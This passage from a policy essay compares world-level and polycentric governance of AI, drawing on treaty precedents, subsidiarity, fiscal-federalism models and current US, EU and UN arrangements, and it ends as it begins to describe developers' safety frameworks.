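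A single world authority over AI could be slow to agree on rules, as global trade talks have been. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. It also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. The next round opened in 2001 and never reached a full agreement.

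An AI treaty negotiation that started in May 2019 and took 91 months would finish in December 2026. In May 2019, OpenAI had not yet released the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write a few passable paragraphs. Cihon and colleagues add that talks on new technologies go badly when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments, and both are true of AI.

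Agreements among many countries can take effect quickly. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came into force in 1989, less than a year and a half after governments signed it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took from 1997 to 2005, but its successor, the Paris Agreement, came into force less than a year after its adoption in December 2015, partly because it required so little of governments.

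**Breadth and depth.** The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement made most of the duties non-binding so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. Countries set their own targets and review them together. The United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

The ozone treaty came closest to having both breadth and depth. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and it sets binding dates for ending the production of listed chemicals. Richer members pay for poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and members restrict trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can tighten the timetable for a listed chemical, and the change also binds those who voted against it.

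The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a single world-level decision procedure that has worked for decades on a narrow subject. It is probably the most encouraging precedent for a binding AI agency. But only a few companies made the main chemicals, they could develop substitutes at an affordable cost, and no military expected the chemicals to decide the next war. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it lacks the other two advantages.

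**Policy coordination.** Narrow bodies can also work against each other, as the same treaty shows. Governments acting under the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Under the Kyoto Protocol, many of the same governments promised to cut greenhouse gases, including HFCs. They resolved the conflict only with the Kigali Amendment of 2016 (Cihon and colleagues give 2015), which reduces HFCs over several decades.

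Cihon and colleagues take this as evidence that divided authority can do harm. That is fair, though the two treaties had nearly the same members, who could have agreed to remove the contradiction at any time. AI could produce a similar conflict if competition authorities promoted open-weight models in order to weaken dominant companies while security agencies tried to keep the most dangerous models unpublished. Separate bodies can also gradually converge, as many trade agreements did before the WTO absorbed much of their work, but in trade this took almost half a century.

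Powerful states usually gain most from forum shopping, the practice of choosing among several institutions. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development body to deal with intellectual property, richer countries moved the subject to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO. Weaker parties sometimes gain from switching forums too. Campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked UN forum and obtained a ban in the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A strict AI treaty would have the same gap if the countries that train the leading models stayed out, and the gap would be more dangerous.

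The internet combines a small central function with widely scattered authority. Computers everywhere need the same record of who runs each top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, so one list has to be authoritative. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates that list, and until 2016 it did so under a contract with the American government. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains, but ICANN refused because it wanted to stay neutral.

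Many bodies other than ICANN handle cybercrime, human rights and warfare online, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum has no mandate to negotiate agreements on these issues. ICANN's central role is stable because almost everyone gains from using the same list of domain names, and those who dislike it could in principle set up another. An AI developer might gain a great deal by ignoring a shared safety limit, so a central AI body could not rely on developers' self-interest to keep them within it.

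### Nuclear weapons without a world authority

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because states considered a single authority and then had to manage the weapons without one. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international body that would control all dangerous atomic activities, from mines to reactors. It would be able to inspect any country, and no great power would be able to veto punishment for violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The talks deadlocked within months, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

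Conditions for a world authority have rarely been better than they were in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Only one country had the atomic bomb, two world wars were fresh in memory, and according to Bostrom most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured proposals of this kind. AI already has several strong producers in rival countries, so the plan's failure supports Ball's doubts about a political path to a world authority over AI.

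Governments set up several separate arrangements in its place, none of which can overrule a nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main nuclear exporters formed a group to coordinate limits on their sales.

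In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. The arrangement did much less about the countries already armed. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Bostrom regards the remaining danger as a clear failure of coordination, since both superpowers knew the risk was real and still kept most of their weapons for decades.

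Many authorities therefore slowed the spread of nuclear weapons far better than people expected, but nuclear weapons are physically easier to control than AI models. Inspectors can weigh uranium and look for enrichment plants, whereas a model's parameters are a file that anyone can copy. Advanced chips are easier to count, so limits on training might work a little more like nuclear controls than limits on copying would. Nuclear controls also survived when a country abandoned them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later without giving one to everybody else, whereas a country that published a dangerous open-weight model would make it available to everyone.

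### Elinor Ostrom's argument against waiting

Elinor Ostrom applied her theory to the global problem of climate change in a 2009 report for the World Bank and in a later article, *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010). The article begins with the standard theory of collective action, which predicts that nobody will cut emissions voluntarily because everyone can free ride on others' cuts. On this view, only an outside authority with enforceable rules can solve the problem.

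Ostrom had two reasons to doubt the prediction. Field studies and laboratory experiments had shown that a surprising number of small and medium-sized groups do cooperate, especially when people can build a reputation for being trustworthy and believe that most others are complying. Cutting emissions also brings local benefits, whatever happens in the rest of the world. An insulated house costs less to heat, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air.

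She concluded that households, cities, states and regions should act immediately, learn from one another and let their efforts add up. A world treaty would need most of them to make the same changes anyway, and waiting for one, she wrote, "maximizes the risk involved for everyone". She still called a treaty a major step that leaders should take as soon as they could agree on its terms, and she never treated local action as a substitute for it.

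Much of Ostrom's evidence consisted of promises. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5% below their 1990 level, and ten states in the north-east and mid-Atlantic planned to cut power-plant emissions by 10% by 2018. The EU had gone further with a market in emission permits for about 12,000 industrial plants. Ostrom admitted that these efforts had not yet produced a major reduction in emissions worldwide.

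She was also candid about what could go wrong:

- **Leakage:** a factory that faces strict limits in Europe may move to a country without any.
- **Inconsistent policies:** companies may not invest in a cleaner technology if it suits the rules of only a few regions.
- **Poor certification:** in a random sample of 93 carbon-saving projects, most had been approved by consultants who lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked or spent only a few hours on each case.
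- **Gaming:** makers of a refrigerant could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product as from selling the refrigerant itself, so some apparently produced the by-product for the credits.
- **Free riding:** many governments and companies were increasing their emissions while others paid to cut theirs.

Each of these problems has a counterpart in AI. A developer could move its training to a country with laxer rules, for example, or choose an evaluator who spends an afternoon on a test that needs a month. Ostrom replied that some of these problems would also exist under a treaty. The refrigerant scheme supports her, because it operated under the Kyoto Protocol. The EU later barred the scheme's credits from its market, so an independent authority helped to correct a fault in a global scheme.

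The results since 2010 are mixed. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than a tenth higher in the mid-2020s than when Ostrom wrote. Emissions fell in the EU and the United States and rose strongly in China and India. California met its 2020 emissions target about four years early. Later studies have mostly found that carbon prices reduced emissions where they applied, usually modestly, and that less industry moved away than critics had feared.

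Solar power may be the best evidence for Ostrom's case for polycentric governance. German subsidies created a large market, Chinese manufacturers expanded to serve it, and the price of panels fell so far that countries with no climate policy began to buy them. No world authority planned this. Still, nobody can observe what emissions would have been if a binding agency had governed them since 1990, so it is impossible to tell from the record which approach would have cut them more.

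The argument for polycentric climate governance applies only partly to AI. Climate damage depends on the total amount of greenhouse gas, so every tonne that a city avoids emitting helps a little, even if its neighbour does nothing. Some harms from AI, such as fraud and faulty decisions about loans or benefits, add up in the same way, and a country that reduces them protects its own people first. The danger from open-weight models does not add up this way, because a model released in one lax country can be used anywhere.

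The other difference is time, because none of the five cases shows whether many authorities could contain a danger that spread within weeks. The cases don't show whether a world authority could either, and governments would first have to negotiate one, as slowly as they negotiated the Uruguay Round. Faster technology makes it more important to follow Ostrom's advice and act before there is a treaty, but it also leaves less time for separate efforts to have a combined effect.

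## Which decisions about AI belong at which level of government?

Governments that want to act on AI before there is a world treaty have to divide the work among themselves. The usual guide is subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it well. Its main sources also use it to justify moving decisions to higher levels, and one uses it to argue for a world authority, so it is not simply a preference for local government, as people often assume.

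### A test that works in both directions

The classic statement of subsidiarity is Pope Pius XI's letter on the social order, *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), which calls it an injustice to give a higher body "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do". Pius thought that guilds and similar associations had almost disappeared, and that the State had taken on so many of their tasks that it could no longer cope. He wanted the State to hand tasks back partly so that it could do properly what it alone could do. He also conceded that, because conditions had changed, only large associations could now do many things that small ones once did.

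The lower bodies Pius described included trades and professions as well as governments. By extension, a hospital's doctors or a teachers' association would have a claim to settle some questions about AI before any ministry did.

Pope John XXIII extended the principle of subsidiarity to the whole world in *Pacem in Terris* (Vatican, 1963), six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that some problems, above all those of peace and security, affect all of humanity. Governments keep failing to solve them however often they meet, because they are equals and none has enough influence over the rest. Public authority exists to secure the common good, so he reasoned that it must be as large as the problem and that morality requires a public authority with worldwide power. He wanted all nations to consent to it, since people would suspect an authority imposed by strong states of serving those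 states. Subsidiarity would limit it to problems too hard for individual states to solve.

The argument's weak step is inferring that only a general world authority can solve a problem because no state can solve it alone. Governments protected the ozone layer, for example, with a binding procedure for one narrow subject. Requiring every government's consent also lets any government block the authority's creation, including one that profits from the problem.

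The Vatican has since applied subsidiarity to AI. Its note *Antiqua et Nova* invoked the principle in calling for regulatory decisions at several levels of society, according to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Catholic Outlook's commentary on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of the same name. The encyclical, published in May 2026, gave the Church's teaching on AI much greater authority than the note had. Calling for several levels does not settle which level should make which decision, and the EU has a more exact test for that.

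Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the treaty's *Common Provisions*, applies wherever the Union shares a power with its members. It lets the Union act only if both of these are true:

- The member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether at central, regional or local level.
- The Union can achieve it better, because of the scale or effects of the action.

The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* calls these conditions necessity and added value. Under the second, even if every country fails to contain some danger from AI, the task should go to a world body only if that body would do better.

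The core idea of subsidiarity, according to the website E-International Relations, is that the central body bears the burden of proof. That helps only if people agree on what has to be proved. Da Silva (2022), in *Subsidiarity and the allocation of governmental powers*, argues that subsidiarity alone often cannot identify who should hold a power, because the answer depends mainly on how the underlying interests are balanced. His point applies to AI. Whether a city council is right to ban facial recognition, for example, depends on whether the aim is to protect privacy or to find missing children.

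*Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (Pogge, 1992) proposes dispersing sovereignty vertically so that no single level holds all the power. Government authority and patriotic feeling would be spread over many territorial units, with smaller ones nested inside larger ones. Pogge started from human rights and thought that global institutions affect living conditions more deeply than anything else, so reform had to reach that level too. He expected it to make peace more likely and severe poverty rarer. *Europa y una federación global* (Pogge, 1997) argues that Kant wavered between a federation of states and a world republic because he wrongly believed that sovereignty cannot be divided. Pogge saw the emerging European Union as an example of the arrangement that Kant had missed.

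Vincent Ostrom valued federalism for a similar reason, as an alternative to the belief that every society needs one supreme centre. In *The Meaning of American Federalism*, Ostrom (1991) also drew on the American founder Alexander Hamilton's warning that a government must be able to enforce its decisions on individuals, and that a confederation that can address only its member governments is not a government. By this standard, Ostrom wrote, the United Nations is an organisation of states, not a government, while the European Community was acquiring some features of a government. The European Commission's power to fine an AI company directly is one such feature, and no world body has a comparable power over AI.

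### What a common rule costs

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates stated the case for local decisions as a theorem. It applies when a region's choice has no effects outside it, acting centrally saves no money, and a central government would impose the same level of a service on everyone. Under these conditions, letting each region choose for itself is at least as good as any common level, and better if the regions want different things. The case for local choice weakens when any of the three conditions fails.

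Two hypothetical regions regulate AI on a scale of strictness. Region A wants strictness 2 and region B wants 6. Each region's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the rule it has and the rule it wants. A common rule at 4 is two units from what each region wants, so total dissatisfaction is 4 + 4 = 8. Separate rules reduce the total to zero because each region gets what it wants.

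Now suppose A's lax rule harms people in B. This is a spillover, an effect of one jurisdiction's decision on people outside it. Let the harm be *k* for every unit by which A's rule falls short of 6. With separate rules, A falls short by 4, so the total cost is 4*k*. With the common rule, A falls short by only 2, so the total cost is 8 + 2*k*. Separate rules are therefore better only when *k* is below 4.

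That threshold assumes that the centre keeps its rule at 4 however large the harm is. A sensible centre would make the common rule stricter as the harm grew. The best common rule is 4 + *k*/4, and separate rules do better than it only when *k* is below about 3.3.

A more basic objection is that a central authority need not impose the same rule everywhere. National governments build different roads in different places, and they could also vary AI rules by region. In the example, a central authority that knew what both regions wanted would leave B at 6 and require 2 + *k*/2 from A. The table gives the total cost of each arrangement.

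| Arrangement | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules (A at 2, B at 6) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Common rule at 4 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Best common rule | 11.5 | 14 | 15.5 |
| Different central rules for A and B | 7 | 12 | 15 |

Central rules that differ by region do best in every case, even when the harm is small. But the centre would not have to write a separate law for each region. When *k* is 4, it could set a minimum of 4 for everyone. A would move up to 4, and B would choose to stay at 6. *Tobin Meets Oates* reaches a related result for publicly provided services when people care about what others receive. For a range of such preferences, a central minimum that local governments may exceed is more efficient than any other system the paper analyses.

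If a central authority can tailor its rules to each region, the remaining arguments for letting regions write their own are about knowledge and politics. The central authority has to find out what each region wants, and regions have reasons to exaggerate. In a central legislature, a bare majority of regions can also write rules that suit themselves and put the burden on the rest. Voters who expect this may elect representatives with more extreme views than their own to bargain harder for them.

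Regions can sometimes deal with a spillover without a central authority. When *k* is 4, moving A from 2 to 4 costs A 4 and saves B 8. B could pay A 6 to make the change, leaving each better off by 2. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model in which voluntary payments between regions lead to an efficient result, but presents it as a possible exception to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency. If many regions were in B's position, each would prefer that another paid.

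The more usual remedy for spillovers is a matching grant, in which the central government adds to whatever a region spends, at a higher rate when the spillover is larger. The region still decides how much to do. An international fund could match countries' spending on AI safety testing, at a higher rate for tests whose results help other countries. Matching grants are less useful for preventing a single irreversible act, because one country could still commit it even if most countries did a bit more to prevent it.

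*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that large spillovers between regions can reduce the advantage of central government when regions would spend more on their own than a central government would, since each region then gains more from its neighbours' spending. This could apply to AI safety research. If several countries already pay for a lot of it and publish the results, the fact that everyone benefits is no reason to put one office in charge.

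### Schools, hospitals, courts and open-weight models

A rule on homework chatbots is close to Oates's pure case of a local decision, because it has few effects outside the school, and a school that chooses badly can copy its neighbour the next term. Other decisions about AI in schools are less local. A head teacher would struggle to find out whether a product leaks pupils' data, and a faulty system for grading entrance exams affects universities far away. The EU's AI Act sets common rules for software that grades students or decides admissions, and it mostly bans systems that infer pupils' emotions, but it does not set homework policy.

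Countries can save money by sharing studies of medical AI, because testing whether a model can find tumours in scans costs about the same whether one country relies on the results or twenty do. But a model that works on one hospital's patients and scanners may do worse at another. It makes sense for a few well-equipped bodies to test the model, for national health systems to decide whether to pay for it, and for each hospital to check it on its own patients. The EU already treats medical devices roughly this way. One certificate lets a manufacturer sell a device throughout the EU, while each country decides what its health system will buy.

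Liability law, which determines who pays for harm, can differ between countries without doing much damage, because victims can often sue where the harm happened. A developer in a lenient country then still has to pay under the stricter rules of the country where its model injured someone. The EU has partly unified its rules through a revised directive on defective products, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026. It covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so much of the remaining law stays national. At any level of government, liability is limited because a court has to be able to reach the developer's money, and no company has enough to pay for a catastrophe.

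The release of a dangerous open-weight model is the opposite of the homework case. One lax jurisdiction can be enough for a disaster, so *k* is very large and separate rules do badly. States acting alone cannot achieve the aim, which meets the first half of the EU's test. The second half requires that a higher body would do better, and a world agency might not if it could not stop a determined state. Subsidiarity therefore supports a common decision here but does not guarantee that anyone can carry it out. It also limits that decision to a minimum standard for the few most dangerous releases, since that would be enough, and countries could be stricter if they wished. Decisions about ordinary open-weight models can stay with developers and national governments.

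The right level of government also depends on the stage of a model's development or use. A developer designs and trains a model once for everyone, whereas thousands of schools, hospitals and employers decide separately how to use it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), which proposes a federal and polycentric system for AI, criticises regulators for concentrating on late stages such as deployment and monitoring. By then, design choices have already had wide effects that are hard to undo. If this criticism is right, the higher levels of government have paid too little attention to design and training, where they are most needed.

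### How the United States divides the work

American states wrote detailed rules for frontier developers before Congress did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier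 developers, which begin in 2028.

The states copied one another, which made some rules weaker and others stricter. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, removing the ban and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Illinois later took the same basic approach and added the audits. Because the laws are similar, developers don't have to write a different framework for each state, but legislators learn less than they would have from three really different laws.

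California's SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That fits subsidiarity quite well, since a city council has no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Supporters of a federal override make the same argument about state laws, saying that fifty sets of rules would burden developers who sell to the whole country. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome, and told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

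An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. None of these had overridden the state laws on frontier AI by November 2026, when California's law was in force and New York had opened registration for developers.

The example of the two regions helps show what kind of federal law would be justified. If one state's lax rules harm other states, the remedy is a federal minimum that states may exceed. Justifying a federal maximum requires showing that one state's strict rules harm outsiders. For example, a California rule could delay a model that people in Ohio want to use, and they have no vote in California. But the harm is probably small when the rules mainly require developers to publish and report information. A federal law that removed these duties without replacing them would in practice move the decision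 down to the companies, and its supporters would have to show that companies can manage catastrophic risks well on their own.

The federal government has power over frontier models in the meantime. In June 2026, it used export controls rather than a new AI law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act assigns supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission and supervision of most uses of AI to the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer the models in the EU, wherever they are based. National authorities supervise most of the systems built with these models, such as software that ranks job applicants. This division follows Oates's reasoning fairly closely, because one model reaches all 27 countries and testing it requires scarce experts, while a Finnish inspector is better placed to visit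 a Finnish employer. The Act does not cover military and national security uses, which stay with the member states.

The division of tasks between the AI Office and national authorities can change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office also supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The argument for this is that the office already knows the model, but national authorities would no longer monitor some of the most widely used products in their own countries.

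The European Artificial Intelligence Board brings together representatives of the member states. It advises and coordinates but cannot overrule a national authority. In *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, Decker describes the Board as a polycentric system inside the EU's wider structure and argues that it could broaden participation and make regulation more responsive. His evidence is a preliminary map of the bodies involved and their relations, which cannot yet show whether the Board has changed any decision.

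In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These are AI systems for uses such as hiring, credit and education, where a faulty system can seriously harm people, and AI in some products that already have safety rules. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the first group and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the second, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

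Member states have little room to fill the gap. In areas of shared power they may legislate only where the Union has not, as the European Parliament explains, and one purpose of the AI Act is to stop countries from adding restrictions that it does not authorise. The postponement therefore applied to all 27 countries, including any that were ready to start. In the United States, by contrast, Illinois could still require audits when New York weakened its bill. The EU could reduce this drawback of central rules by letting countries apply the high-risk duties early.

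### Do companies escape strict rules or spread them?

When authorities set different rules, companies can move an activity to the jurisdiction with the laxest ones, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Governments could then compete for companies by weakening their rules until none has adequate ones.

Economists have studied this most closely for taxes. When a region raises its tax on capital, some of the capital moves to its neighbours and increases their revenue. Each region therefore keeps its tax low, and Agrawal and colleagues note that public services are typically underfunded as a result. The problem is smaller when a national government sets the tax, because moving capital to another region no longer avoids it, but the problem remains between countries. The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25%. In 2021 more than 130 countries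 agreed on a minimum of 15% for large multinational companies, but the United States later negotiated an exemption for its own companies.

Even in theory, competition between governments does not always weaken the rules. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model in which capital that can move between regions also pollutes, and some of the pollution crosses the border. A region that raises its tax drives polluters away and suffers less from their pollution, which offsets the temptation to cut the tax. For AI the offset would be small, because a country that drives out a careless developer is hardly safer if its people can still use the developer's model or be harmed by it.

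The evidence from AI is more limited. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report industry warnings that compliance costs will drive development to less restrictive places, and that governments are deregulating in the name of innovation and competitiveness. The warnings are weak evidence because they come from companies that would save money if legislators believed them. The EU's postponement is stronger evidence because legislators delayed their own rules while worrying about competitiveness. But another of the Commission's reasons was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. A threat to leave can also change a law even if no company moves.

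Strict rules can also spread. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere they operate, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. She argues that this requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and a regulated target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard worldwide than to make a separate product for Europe.

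AI companies meet most of these conditions. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to obey the AI Act if it sells its model in France. They may not meet the condition about separate versions. A developer normally trains a base model once, and it is easier to test the model and write a safety framework for all markets together. Finished products are much easier to vary by market. Apple introduced its AI features in the EU months later than in the United States, and Meta's licence for some of its open-weight Llama models withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

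Legislators also spread rules by copying them from other jurisdictions. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a "high-impact" category that resembles the EU's "high-risk" one, and New York followed California's example.

Strict rules seem to spread when they are fairly cheap to follow and concern the model as a whole, such as a duty to test it or to publish a framework. Expensive rules about particular uses spread less, and legislators are more tempted to postpone them. But the Brussels effect depends on a developer wanting to sell in the strict market. A group that gives away an open-weight model may have no sales to lose, and a military laboratory has no foreign customers. The effect is therefore weakest for some of the decisions with the largest spillovers.

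### Who decides which level decides

In a federal system, the units at each level have final authority over some matters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003). People will disagree about which matters, and somebody has to settle the disagreement. The political scientist William Riker counted a constitution as federal if it offered some guarantee of each level's autonomy, even a mere statement. Ostrom considered that much too weak. The Soviet Union's name included "union" and "soviet", meaning council, but the leaders of the Communist Party ran it as an autocracy.

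The EU lets national parliaments object to a draft law before it passes. They have eight weeks to argue that the draft breaches subsidiarity, and each parliament has two votes. If the objections amount to a third of the votes, the "yellow card" procedure requires the body that proposed the law to review it, though it may keep the draft if it gives reasons. If a majority objects and the Commission still keeps the draft, the "orange card" procedure lets the EU's legislators reject it on subsidiarity grounds alone.

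National parliaments have used the yellow card three times, against proposals on the right to strike in 2012, a European prosecutor in 2013 and workers posted abroad in 2016. The Commission withdrew only the first proposal, and denied that it breached the principle. Parliaments have never used the orange card, but they filed 34 formal objections in 2022, up from 9 in 2020.

The Court of Justice can review a law after it passes, but it has never struck one down for breaching subsidiarity, according to a 2021 European Parliament working paper. The Court asks only whether the legislators were entitled to think, on the basis of a detailed statement, that the Union could achieve the aim better. The AI Act's preamble contains a general statement of this kind. In August 2024 the French National Assembly brought the first case by a national parliament, against a law on asylum. Only 60 of its 577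 members started the action, so a minority in one parliament may now be able to bring a subsidiarity challenge before the Court.

The EU's central institutions mostly judge their own claims to power. The United States has a similar bias, because the Supreme Court, a federal body, decides whether federal law overrides state law. In a 1985 case about public transport in San Antonio, it held that states should rely mainly on the political process to protect their powers from Congress, although later rulings restored some limits. The European Parliament's working paper suggests a remedy for Europe, a separate chamber whose judges would come from the lower level of government, as the presidents of national constitutional courts.

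At the global level, by contrast, decisions about AI tend to stay with national governments even when their effects are worldwide, because no institution can generally take those decisions away from them. Giving a world AI agency the power to define its own tasks would correct this, but the agency could then extend its authority to anything AI affects, however short its first list of tasks was. Governments could instead fix the list in a treaty and let a panel of judges from national courts settle disputes about it. The governments would then control how the list grew, but they would have to agree again each time a new kind of danger appeared.

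## Do today's AI authorities work together as a system?

No treaty divides the work on AI between levels of government, and today's authorities were mostly set up separately. By 2024 there had been more than 600 developments in AI regulation and enforcement (Global Trade Alert, 2024), and governments were drawing on ten policy areas for their AI rules. The number of developments doesn't measure how much control these authorities have.

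### What each authority can do

The bodies with the most members have the least power over any particular model. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but its AI bodies can only provide information. A few governments and the model's developer can block its release.

| Authority | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Inform governments and bring them together | Cannot make rules |
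| World AI Cooperation Organization | Organise cooperation and training | Not yet fully operating |
| OECD | Inform, set principles, collect company reports | Companies report voluntarily |
| Council of Europe convention | Bind the states that ratify it | No fines, and national defence is outside it |
| Government AI institutes | Test models and inform | Mostly need the developer's consent |
| International standards bodies | Set technical standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
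| Medical and aviation regulators | Certify, fine and block products | One sector and one territory each |
| Financial regulators | Set standards for banks and fine them | Little direct power over model developers |
| European Commission | Fine developers and block models | Only the European market |
| US government | Block models through export controls | No general licensing law |
| Developers | Block their own releases | Lose money when they do |
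| Evaluators, auditors and insurers | Inform, certify, refuse cover | Depend on developers for access or fees |

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. In their preliminary report, they identified more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and concentrated in companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Governments and others are to meet every year in the Dialogue, but CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that not all countries support it. The day before the Dialogue's launch, the United States told the Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

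The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator above states. Costa Rica suggested a modest first goal for 2027, including common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that can be used across borders. Chatham House expects such work to help mainly countries outside the US-China rivalry, since the UN cannot bind either country.

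The announced aims of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are cooperation, global governance in general terms and help for developing countries, although it sounds like a world authority. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and the first members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November WAICO had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported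 that China was the first to approve the agreement at home and was still preparing the organisation for full operation.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened for signature the only binding treaty devoted to AI. States that ratify it must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. A conference of the member states reviews progress but cannot fine a company or stop a model.

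The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, works through persuasion. It adopted principles for AI in 2019, and 44 countries had accepted them by early 2025, as Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues report in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). It also collects companies' reports on how they follow a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7, a group of large democracies, agreed in 2023.

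In late 2023, Britain announced the first government institute for testing frontier models. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and others followed, and ten members formed an international network in November 2024. Most of these institutes have no legal right to see a model, so they depend on agreements with developers. But the European Commission's AI Office, which belongs to the network, can demand access.

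International standards bodies turn broad principles into technical instructions. By early 2025, a British register listed 254 AI standards, published or in preparation. The largest number came from a 59-country joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. One of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 42001, lets an outside auditor certify that a company has procedures for managing AI risks. The certificate covers only those procedures, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model.

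Regulators in medicine, aviation and finance have stronger powers because they could license or punish companies long before AI. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep an AI medical device off the market and has authorised more than a thousand. Aviation regulators normally want to trace each piece of safety-critical software back to a written requirement, which is hardly possible with a neural network because it learns from data. The American and European aviation agencies have therefore started with limited uses of AI.

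Financial regulators hold a bank responsible for the models it uses, even those it bought from someone else. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of major economies, warned that banks could come to depend on the same few AI suppliers. A bank regulator can make a bank prepare for a supplier's failure, but it has much less influence over how the supplier trains its models. Sector regulators usually see a general-purpose model only after someone has built it into a device, an aircraft or a bank's services.

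### Companies that make and check the rules

Developers write some of the most detailed rules for frontier models. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. These frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. The developer tests the model during or after training. If the model reaches a threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards before release and sometimes better protection against theft.

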